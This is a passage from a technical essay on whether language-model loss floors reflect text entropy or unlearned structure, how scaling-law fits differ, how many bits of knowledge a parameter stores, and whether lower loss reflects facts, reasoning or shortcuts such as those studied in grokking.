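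In 2020, the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* drew the opposite conclusion from similar curves, saying that the progress up to GPT-3 was "not even half way there" in absolute loss. It relied on an older law with no constant term, in which the loss keeps falling towards zero. According to the refit, a model with GPT-3's size and amount of training text would have a loss of 2.01, of which less than 10% is above the floor. The conclusions differ mainly because only the refit has a floor.

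The floor is also uncertain within a single formula. In their refit, Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03, which is half the example model's distance from it. The original DeepMind constants, unrounded, give the example model a predicted loss of 1.79, which is below the refit's floor of 1.82, although both fits describe the same experiment.

### What the fitted floor absorbs

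Even a precise value of E would not have to equal the optimal loss. Hoffmann and colleagues derive their formula by comparing three predictors: the best possible one of any kind, the best transformer with N parameters (transformers are the type of network behind nearly all language models), and the transformer that training actually produces. The formula assumes that the best transformer approaches the best possible predictor as N grows. Suppose instead that it always falls short by some amount c, because part of the text depends on computations that no transformer in the experiment learns. Every measured loss then includes c, and the fit returns

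$$E = H + c$$

where H is the entropy of the text. The measured losses can't separate the two, because adding the same constant to every run raises E and leaves the rest of the curve as it was.

For example, suppose every tested model has a loss of 4 bits on one token in fifty that an unlimited predictor would predict with certainty. This adds 0.08 bits, or about 0.055 nats, to the average loss. The example model is then 0.06 nats above the fitted floor but 0.11 above the optimum. If this happened on one token in five, the model would still be 0.06 nats above the floor but about 0.6 above the optimum.

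Finzi and colleagues produced a gap of this kind in an experiment. They generated random rows of cells, updated each row 8 times with Rule 30, and trained transformers on the resulting pairs of rows. By Shannon's measure, a pair has the same total entropy whichever row comes first. Models given the starting row first reached a loss equal to this entropy, but models given the final row first, which had to infer the starting row from it, stayed above it. A scaling law fitted to such runs would include in its loss floor any part of the gap that didn't shrink with scale.

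A constant fitted to a few hundred training runs equals H only if c is zero, but not every paper distinguishes the two. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, says that the irreducible floor is precisely the loss of the best possible predictor. That is correct for H, which is one term in an exact decomposition of the loss, but not necessarily for a fitted constant. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that handle both text and images, points out that reading the floor as entropy assumes each design could eliminate its own approximation error with enough scale. It adds that a difference between separately fitted floors is not reliable evidence that the entropy limits differ.

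Some of c may be loss that no computer could remove, such as the loss on plaintexts that follow their hashes. But c may also include loss that a larger network would remove. Gu and colleagues' small models learned almost none of the facts in the rare biographies in their training data, while larger models learned them. If a scaling law had been fitted only to the small models, its c would have included the loss on those facts. This part of c matters more for the dispute, because real models could still remove it.

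Ordinary test text mixes all of these. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on 19 collections of text and found it highest, at 1.11 bits per byte, on a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. Nobody can predict the random numbers in a question, but the answer follows from the question. The average loss doesn't show how much comes from the numbers and how much from the answers.

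### Different floors from the same runs

Newer scaling laws show how much the floor depends on the choice of formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, object to the way the Chinchilla law simply adds the size and data terms. Adding them implies that extra parameters bring the same benefit however much text the model trains on. In real runs, more parameters and more text help each other. Their law adds one exponent, k, to represent this:

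$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1, it is the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to their own runs and to those of an earlier project, Farseer. The best-fitting values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, and the floor dropped sharply for both sets of runs. The table applies each set of constants to the example model with 10¹² parameters and 3 × 10¹³ tokens.

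| Runs | Law | Fitted floor | Predicted loss | Distance above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Additive, original constants | 1.69 | 1.79 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla | Additive, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.87 | 0.06 |
| Videau and colleagues | Additive | 1.75 | 1.84 | 0.09 |
| Videau and colleagues | With exponent k | 1.14 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Farseer | Additive | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
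| Farseer | With exponent k | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Losses can be compared only within one set of runs, because each set uses different text. Within each of the last two sets, changing the formula makes the estimated distance from the floor about four times as large. The new law also predicts that the example model's loss will fall well below the additive law's floor.

It is hard to say which floor is closer to the truth. On the three largest runs that Videau and colleagues held back for testing, the new law was off by 0.7% on average and the additive law by 5.2%. But on the seven largest Farseer runs, the errors were nearly the same, at 2.3% and 2.5%, even though the laws' floors are 0.03 and 0.45. Videau and colleagues explain that a constant floor and a slowly shrinking term look alike until models are large enough for the loss to level off. None of their runs got that far, so they don't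 conclude that the loss can fall to almost nothing. The example model would need at least 40,000 times the computation of any run in these fits, so its predicted losses deserve little trust.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found the same thing for program code. The Chinchilla formula put the lowest possible loss well above zero, while the more flexible Farseer formula put it close to zero. The paper suggests that the lower value may be more realistic for models that can take in a lot of text at once, because many stretches of code have only one possible continuation given enough of the preceding text.

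Estimates can vary widely even under a single formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) kept the additive law and searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. They used four sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and extended the fits to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

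All this weakens the test described earlier, in which researchers subtract the floor from each loss and check whether the remainders fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line flattens if the assumed floor is too low, so progress seems to be ending, and bends downwards if the floor is too high, so progress seems to speed up. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says that the test needs an extremely accurate estimate of the floor, which researchers often don't have until they have fitted the curve. For six models in the Pythia series, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

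### The entropy of English

An independent estimate of the entropy of English would help, but recent estimates come from the losses of language models, so they too depend on what the models have learned. The slow fall in loss that Scheibner and colleagues found on web pages also appeared on Wikipedia pages, while losses on poems were higher and seemed to level off. With longer context, a growing share of tokens became almost certain. To check that these long-range patterns were in the text itself, the researchers counted pairs of characters without using a model. On web pages, even characters thousands of places apart were slightly correlated.

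In 1990, Hilberg argued that Shannon's experiments fitted a different rule from the one Shannon proposed, with the uncertainty per character falling as one over the square root of the context length. Under that rule, going from 100 to 10,000 characters would reduce the uncertainty to a tenth, and with longer contexts it would approach zero. The models' losses fall much more slowly, but Scheibner and colleagues still consider them consistent with an entropy that eventually vanishes. If it does, an unlimited predictor reading a long enough text would have almost no loss per character, and nearly all of a real model's loss there would be excess.

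Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain why models need so much training text to use long contexts. The further apart two tokens are, the weaker the statistical connection between them. Random variation hides the weak connections in a small amount of text, and halving that variation takes four times as much text. More training text therefore reveals connections over longer distances. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how fast the connections weaken with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with more context, and used these two measurements to predict how quickly the loss would fall with more data. The prediction matched small models trained on Wikipedia articles and on simple children's stories.

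They also assume that the uncertainty approaches its limit as a power of the context length n:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

They estimated γ at about 0.27 for Wikipedia and 0.33 for the stories. At those values, a context ten times as long would roughly halve the remaining distance to the limit. They measured γ on fairly short contexts, so the estimates may not hold for long ones. Still, a floor fitted to models with one context length, such as the 2,048 tokens in the Farseer runs, is at best a floor for that length.

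Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give one of the most recent estimates in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They tested 77 versions of public models on web text from August 2026 and estimated the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, but also considered values from 0.260 to 0.334. That is about 0.46 bits per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48, all less than half of Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. At four or five bytes per token, the range is about 0.3 nats per token wide, five times the distance between the example model and its floor.

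A model's confidence doesn't establish how close it is to the lowest possible loss. For three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, the average uncertainty in the model's predictions closely matched its average loss at long context lengths. They note that this would happen if the models were very good approximations of the true probabilities, but that it could have other explanations. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a simple one, which is that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if its predictions are poor. For example, a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, because if it gives "the" a probability of 5%, then "the" comes next 5% of the time.

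### Information for a reader with limited computation

Shannon's entropy describes what an observer with unlimited computation could predict. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited observers. Let V be the set of predictors the observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

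where H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves after seeing X. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

In Christiano's encrypted rock-paper-scissors, an observer with unlimited computing power can get about 1.58 bits of information about a move from its encrypted form, but a player who can't break the cipher gets no usable information. Decrypting the move makes all 1.58 bits usable. Computation can therefore create usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory processing a message can never add information about its source.

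This makes it possible to split a model's excess loss in two. Let V be all the predictors that anyone could realistically build and run. Then

$$L - H = (L - H_V) + (H_V - H)$$

where H_V now means the lowest loss any of them achieves on the text. The difference H_V − H contains hashes and similar problems, and no real model will ever reduce it. The difference L − H_V is what better models could still remove. Yudkowsky's best-known example concerns H_V − H, while the practical question of how much further models can go concerns L − H_V. A fitted floor gives neither, since it combines H with whatever the tested models failed to learn.

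Averaging the predictions of several models can show that some loss is removable without estimating a floor. If two models each have a loss of 2.00 and averaging their predictions gives a loss of 1.97, then at least 0.03 was removable, because running both models is feasible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this improvement across several families of models. It shrinks slowly with model size N, roughly as N to the power of −0.08 to −0.20, so averaging still helps even for large models. But averaging detects only errors on which the models differ. If they all fail in the same way, the error remains, and their agreement doesn't show how far they are from the lowest possible loss.

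Finzi and colleagues add a measure of how much a limited observer has to learn. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the program's average loss on the data X. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity. It represents the structure that the observer can find in the data, while the second term represents what still looks random. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. This area is zero for random noise, because the loss never falls, and small for very repetitive text, because the loss falls almost at once. A long, steady decline means that the network is learning a lot of structure.

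The best program for a limited observer can be longer than the program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name when the detective reveals it, a model has to work out the solution from the clues, but the author may have picked the murderer first and then written the clues to fit. In the earlier experiment, where models had to estimate missing probabilities from a sequence of symbols, epiplexity was highest when only some of the probabilities were missing, because the models then needed two methods instead of one.

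Limited computation can also make the learner's task more complex. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, and anyone with enough time can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly. Someone with less time does better to learn which shapes stay still, which travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. This takes much more knowledge than the rule itself.

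Finzi and colleagues found something similar with Rule 54, another cellular automaton. Some models had to predict a later row directly, while others worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more about the patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think these models had probably learned simply to apply the rule repeatedly.

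The general theory is less developed than these examples suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which grows very slowly. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the learner's program can be than the generator's, but they don't prove it.

The examples also don't show that a limited predictor must be more intelligent than its source, since a model that can't run a short procedure can use a long list of patterns instead.

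A model with a higher loss can even learn more useful knowledge. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. When the position came first, the models had to work out how the game could have reached it. These models had both higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training, they were clearly better than the other models at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

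## Whether lower loss comes from more facts or better reasoning

A model can lower its loss by recalling who directed a film or by working out the next line of a proof, and the average loss combines both gains in a single number. Researchers have tried to measure the two separately, beginning with facts, which are much easier to count.

### Counting facts in bits

Nobody knows how many facts a crawl of the web contains, or how often each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained language models only on short biographies of made-up people. They used a program to generate up to 20 million people, each with random details such as a birth date and an employer, much like those in the biographies that Gu and colleagues later used. The program had 50 ways of wording each detail.

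Because the details are chosen at random, the information in them is easy to count. An employer chosen from a list of 263 carries log₂(263), or 8.0 bits, and a birth date with 67,200 possibilities carries 16.0. All the details of one person, including a pronoun, come to 47.6 bits, and in a set of a million people the name adds about 8.8 more. The model's loss shows how much of this it has stored. If it has stored nothing about a person's employer, its loss on the employer is 8 bits. If it has narrowed the choice to two equally likely companies, its loss is 1 bit, so its weights must hold about 7 bits of information about the employer. The total number of bits stored for all the people, divided by the number of parameters, is the model's knowledge capacity.

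Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many depths and widths stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a million biographies fit into about 28 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. After some further training, the models could answer questions about the people in the biographies, so they had stored more than just the sentences.

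A model stores 2 bits per parameter only under good conditions. Each fact has to appear about 1,000 times in training, and with 100 appearances the capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained model's parameters to 8 bits each doesn't reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduces it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text reduces capacity the most. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, the amount models stored about people fell by a factor of 20 when each person appeared 100 times, and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 appearances. Putting a special marker in front of each useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, cut the factor of 20 to 2.

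### Other estimates

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memory. The models stored more as the dataset grew, until they reached a limit that depended on their size. Part of the difference from the 2 bits per parameter found with biographies probably comes from the task, since a fact in a biography, unlike a random sequence, has to be retrievable under many wordings.

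Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalise. Large models are far past that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. The earlier example model, with a loss of 1.87 nats (2.7 bits) per token, would need about 8 × 10¹³ bits to store its 30 trillion training tokens word for word, even if it used its own predictions to compress them. It can store only a small part and has to predict the rest some other way, which could be as simple as using grammar and common phrases.

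The constant depends a good deal on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test, with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter. This is a problem for methods that assume a fixed constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), for instance, estimates undisclosed model sizes from the models' factual knowledge, assuming a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

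In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how many real facts, mostly from a table of 10 million companies, a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. The number rose in proportion to the model's size. From this trend, they estimated that memorizing Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, would take roughly a trillion parameters, or 67 per fact, and 100 training passes through every fact. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models in their main experiments learned almost nothing accurately.

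Their most relevant result concerns facts that follow from other facts. They trained models on the longitudes of companies and on the difference in longitude between pairs of them. A model that could subtract would need little extra capacity to learn the differences. But the models learned them no better than differences between companies whose longitudes they had never seen, so they seem to have stored each one separately. The models also seem to have stored a fact and its reverse separately, such as the company that a person runs and the person who runs the company. In both cases, they used more capacity on memorization than a little reasoning would have required.

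Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues re-examined all three estimates in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) and gave a reason to doubt that this waste is inevitable. They trained networks on random facts and on facts that follow a rule, such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling". When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per update, as they say earlier studies did, the rule-based facts needed as large a network as the random ones. When they tuned more training settings and trained for longer, the rule-based facts needed a smaller network. The same held for facts that combine two others, such as "A's mother's parent is A's grandparent". These networks were tiny, most with a single layer, so larger models may behave differently.

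When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets of facts, which is very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Their headline result looks like a much bigger break with the past because the width of the network (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But every person or place in these experiments was a separate token with its own row in a table of parameters. In the largest experiment, with 49,920 facts, this table held 99% of all the parameters.

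### A model's memory and a person's

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes. Thomas Landauer, who studied human learning, estimated that a person's long-term memory holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. By these figures, the model can hold about 2,000 times as much as a person.

Landauer's number is low because it measures how much people actually remember. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, he tested people's memory instead of guessing from the brain's hardware. The brain has an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between brain cells. If each held a few bits, the brain could store more than the model, but nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory, and the brain is highly redundant. Landauer's figure is more comparable to a count of the facts a model can produce, although neither is a good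 measure of skills.

Ordinary training text probably can't fill the 250 gigabytes with facts. Suppose a tenth of the 30 trillion tokens each carried 10 bits of factual information, and every fact appeared 1,000 times. The text would then contain only 3 × 10¹⁰ bits of distinct facts, or less than 4 gigabytes. Real text contains many more facts, but most appear too rarely for a model to learn them well. For a very large model, then, how often facts are repeated may limit factual knowledge more than storage space does. Even 4 gigabytes would be about 30 times Landauer's estimate.

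### Recall in published models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how recall depends on both size and repetition in models that people actually use. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software checked whether each reference existed and had the right title, authors, year and publisher, and an AI model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly followed

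$$q=\sigma(1.48\,\log_{10}P+0.46\,\log_{10}S-5.19)$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a topic with 1,000 publications, the formula gives 0.08 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.51 for one with 405 billion. Making a model ten times as large helps as much as moving to a topic with about 1,600 times as many publications. Size and topic together account for 60% of the variation.

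Larger models improved mainly by recalling more obscure material. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while the median for the 405-billion-parameter version was 806. A model with 1 billion parameters answered a request for political science references by listing Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* eight times with different years. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. According to the formula, a score of 0.90 on school dropout would take around 50 trillion parameters. So larger models still have many facts left to learn, and those facts are increasingly rare. The study is correlational, though, and Smith and colleagues had to use publication counts because they couldn't see the models' training text.

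*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, October 2025) seems to contradict this. Marín tested two older families of base models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On the tasks he classes as knowledge, accuracy stayed at 19% to 20% at every model size, while loss fell by 31%. Accuracy at arithmetic, which he classes as a procedure, rose from 2.4% to 31%. On this evidence, larger models get better at procedures but don't learn more facts.

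The two papers measure very different things, however. Smith and colleagues asked for facts that a model either remembers or doesn't. Marín's knowledge test was 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions, including college mathematics and abstract algebra, which require at least as much reasoning as memory. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, and with 250 questions a score of 20% is only about two standard errors lower, so the small models may have been unable to do the questions. In another of the paper's experiments, two of the OPT models start from scores of 50% and 44% on the same benchmark, so the test seems very noisy. The experiments date from January 2024, and Marín warns that newer models may behave differently.

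The loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, apparently in nats. A model that gave each of the four answer letters a probability of 25% would have a loss of only 1.39. If the paper measured the loss on the letter, as its formula suggests, the models could have made the whole improvement by learning that one of four letters should come next. So although the result is good evidence that loss can fall without any gain in accuracy, it is poor evidence that models stop learning facts.

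### Separating the two sources of gain

A better approach is to vary the resources used in training and measure how each ability changes. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) kept total computation fixed and varied how they split it between a larger network and more training text. They tested the models on factual questions and on program code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. The best split favored a larger network for factual questions and more text for code. This difference remained when each skill had the same share of the training text. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

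Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, since programmers also have to remember function names. Tests that covered more programming languages favored larger models, as factual questions did, perhaps because using the rarer languages depended more on recalling facts.

Roberts and colleagues also tested whether ordinary loss measurements reflect knowledge or coding skill. They trained models on mixtures with increasing shares of code and measured their loss on three standard collections of text. As code replaced factual text, the loss rose steadily on two collections of web pages and fell steadily on a collection of programs. None of the three gave a balanced measure of both skills. A developer who tracks only the loss on web pages is therefore mostly measuring knowledge, and could miss an improvement in the skills that code requires.

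In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added parameters without adding much computation. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 64 experts can have many times the parameters of an ordinary one while using about the same computation per token. If storing facts requires parameters and reasoning requires computation, the extra experts should help mainly with facts.

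When researchers trained mixture-of-experts models to memorise an invented phone book, the number of entries a model could learn depended on its total parameters. One model that used only 42 million parameters per token beat an ordinary model ten times that size. When the task was to find the shortest route through a new network of 50 points, extra experts helped little, and performance depended on the number of parameters used for each token. After training on real text, extra experts likewise helped more with trivia questions than with common-sense and mathematics questions. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar result for memorisation. Their models with 32 experts used under a tenth of their parameters at a time, but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity.

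Jelassi and colleagues then compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary models that had the same loss. The mixture-of-experts models knew more facts but reasoned about equally well. Across these two designs, loss was therefore a better guide to reasoning than to factual knowledge, which is the opposite of what one would expect when the test text is web pages.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek (2026) tried the opposite change in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, giving models a memory that takes little computation to use. They added a large table called Engram. The model looks up the last two or three tokens in the table and retrieves a stored list of numbers. They also removed some experts, so that the total number of parameters and the computation per token matched those of the model without the table. A third model had an even larger table. All three are base models trained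 on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Measure | No table | Table | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (nats per token) | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (questions about named people and things) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
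| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

The table of memories helped more with reasoning than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing layers that an ordinary model uses for recall. An ordinary model needs about six layers to get from reading "Wales" as a country to recognising "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. With the table, the early layers don't have to piece such names together, so more layers are left for other work, including reasoning. By one measure of similarity, the output of the fifth layer in the model with the table resembled that of about the twelfth layer in the ordinary model.

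Switching the table off after training reduced the TriviaQA score to 29% of its former value, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. This suggests that the model had stored much of its factual knowledge in the table. The test is harsh, because the rest of the network had learned to rely on the table and was not retrained without it. The loss was lowest when about a fifth to a quarter of the spare parameters went into the table, and it rose again when more went to the table and fewer to the experts.

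These results make it harder to separate gains in factual knowledge from gains in reasoning. Both use the same layers, so a more efficient way to store facts can improve a model's reasoning, and a model that recalls names poorly may reason worse just because of that. The results also show that reasoning scores can rise when the loss barely falls. A reduction of 0.012 nats, less than 1% of the total, came with 5 more points out of 100 on reasoning problems.

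Cheng and colleagues also compared the two models at equal loss. They stopped training the model with the table early, when its loss matched that of the finished model without one, and then gave both models the same further training on long documents. The model with the table found several pieces of information scattered through a long text 97% of the time, against 84% for the other. It scored 87% against 77% on tracking the values of variables through a long text.

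### The case that reasoning comes last

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the best argument that further reductions in loss will have to come from reasoning. It describes what a model has left to learn at each stage of training. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words occur together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense, and each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes longer than the one before.

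By then the model has learned the easy regularities. Its remaining errors are about things like whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer, and which of a dozen scheming dinner guests knows what. The essay compares this to human life. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down the stairs, and people differ mostly in rare decisions, just one of which can send someone to prison. A very small improvement in a person's average decision can matter enormously if it comes from getting those rare decisions right.

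The essay estimated human loss at around 0.7 bits per character and the loss of 2020's models at more than 0.4 bits higher, and argued that this gap contained everything the models failed to understand. That argument has not held up well. Models now predict text better than people do, but they closed the gap partly by knowing more facts, so their lead doesn't show that they learned everything else they were missing.

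The order of learning is also less clear-cut than the essay's stages suggest. Models learn inference late, along with the titles of papers with a few hundred citations. A base model that has learned spelling and grammar still has both to learn, and under the allocation rule from Kulveit's argument, capacity goes first to whichever saves more bits for the space it takes. The essay acknowledges that some problems are so rare that a model can do no better than memorise them. It expects general methods to help with problems that are similar but not identical. The average loss doesn't show how much of the remaining loss comes from such problems.

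### How an average hides reasoning

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text depend on reasoning, and that a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in each of those places. Another 2% are rare facts, on which its loss is 6 bits per token. Its average loss is 2.70 bits. The table shows three ways it might improve while its predictions for the other 97% stay the same. The last column gives the chance that a chain of ten reasoning tokens leads to the right result, if any error spoils the result and the steps are independent.

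| Model | Probability of the right reasoning token | Loss on rare facts | Average loss | Ten steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 6.00 bits | 2.700 bits | 0.1% |
| Better reasoning | 95% | 6.00 bits | 2.691 bits | 60% |
| More facts | 50% | 5.54 bits | 2.691 bits | 0.1% |
| More facts, worse reasoning | 40% | 5.00 bits | 2.683 bits | 0.01% |

The second model used to finish almost no ten-step problems and now finishes most of them, but its average loss has fallen by less than a hundredth of a bit. The third model has exactly the same loss as the second, but has learned only facts. The fourth has the lowest loss and is the worst at reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly warn that a model can improve its average loss by doing much better on simple text and slightly worse on complex text.

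A developer could still easily detect a change of this size by measuring loss over enough text, but couldn't tell from those measurements whether it came from the second row or the third. For the example model with a trillion parameters, the refitted scaling law predicts about the same reduction from doubling the computation. The example also gives a reason not to expect progress to stop soon. Even near the fitted floor, where the loss barely moves, reasoning may still be able to improve greatly, because the tokens that depend on it contribute so little to the total loss.

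Average loss is most useful for comparing models of the same design trained on the same mixture of text. Among the ordinary models that Jelassi and colleagues trained, for instance, larger ones were better at both trivia and reasoning. Average loss is much less reliable when the design, the mixture or the amount of memory differs, as happens with almost any two models from different companies. To find out whether a model reasons better, researchers have to measure its loss separately on passages that depend on inference, or give it new problems that supply all the facts it needs.

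## Whether training produces general procedures or shortcuts

A model can get better at predicting passages that depend on inference without learning to infer in general. It may have learned shortcuts, which are rules that work on typical training examples but fail in some cases where the general procedure would succeed. In Kulveit's example, schoolchildren always subtract the smaller digit from the larger. They correctly get 36 for 58 − 22, and make mistakes only when a column requires borrowing.

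Gradient descent is likely to produce shortcuts because each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from their current position. This favors a partial rule that helps immediately over a complete method that helps only once all its parts are in place. For example, the difference between two even numbers is always even. A network that learns this can rule out half of the possible last digits, reducing its loss on that digit by one bit, long before it learns to borrow.

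Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argues that the shape of today's networks makes the problem worse. GPT-3 is only 96 layers deep but 49,152 neurons wide at its widest point. Lunt thinks a network this wide has room for so many separate patterns that it has little need to compress them into one coherent picture of the world. It might learn that correlation isn't causation once for psychology papers and again for software tests, without learning the general principle. People have to find the principle because they can't memorise the whole internet.

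Lunt's account explains clearly how a model could know a great deal and still reason poorly, though Lunt says it rests on intuition from using the models for programming. It also overstates how much models can memorize, because even very large ones can store only a small part of their training text word for word. They have to find regularities in the rest, and these could be general methods or a large collection of local rules.

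### When the general method becomes cheaper

Small networks sometimes switch from memorised answers to a general method late in training, a change researchers call grokking. In 2021, Power and colleagues described networks that learned their training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Long after the training loss had settled, the same networks became almost perfect on the new examples.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by comparing the efficiency of two circuits, or parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Their main task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, which has 12,769 possible sums. Either circuit can get the training sums right. One stores every training answer separately, and the other calculates the answer using trigonometry. Training included weight decay, a penalty that grows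 with the size of the weights, so a circuit that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights incurs a smaller penalty.

The memorising circuit has to grow with every new example, while the general circuit already covers it. Suppose the general circuit adds 10,000 units to the weight penalty and each memorised example adds 2. Memorising 1,000 examples then adds only 2,000 units. The two circuits add the same amount at 5,000 examples, and beyond that the general circuit adds less. The network still memorises first, because it learns that circuit faster. Once the general circuit has begun to form, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit, even though the network already gets every training example right.

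Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to stay equally confident as the number of examples grew. Networks that used a general method needed weights of the same size regardless of the number of examples.

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. A network that has already found the general method should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough subset of the same examples. As predicted, when the subset was below a threshold of somewhat under 1,500 sums, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, although the network had seen nothing new. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the threshold, as expected if weight decay scales the penalties on both methods equally.

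One-off facts never reach such a crossover, because no general circuit will produce Elvis Presley's birthplace from his name. A model has to store that fact separately, however many other birthplaces it learns. The same network can therefore have a general method for sums and a memorized list of birthplaces.

Varma and colleagues point out two limits of their explanation. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must sometimes favour the general circuit. The sudden switch also depends on the model having no circuits between pure memorisation and the complete method, whereas they expect a language model to contain many circuits of widely varying efficiency.

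The second limit matters a great deal here because shortcuts lie between memorisation and a general procedure. Suppose a set of partial rules takes 3,000 units and handles 95% of the examples, and the network memorises the other 5% using 2 units per example.

| Training examples | Memorise everything | Partial rules plus memorised exceptions | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,100 | 10,000 |
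| 5,000 | 10,000 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
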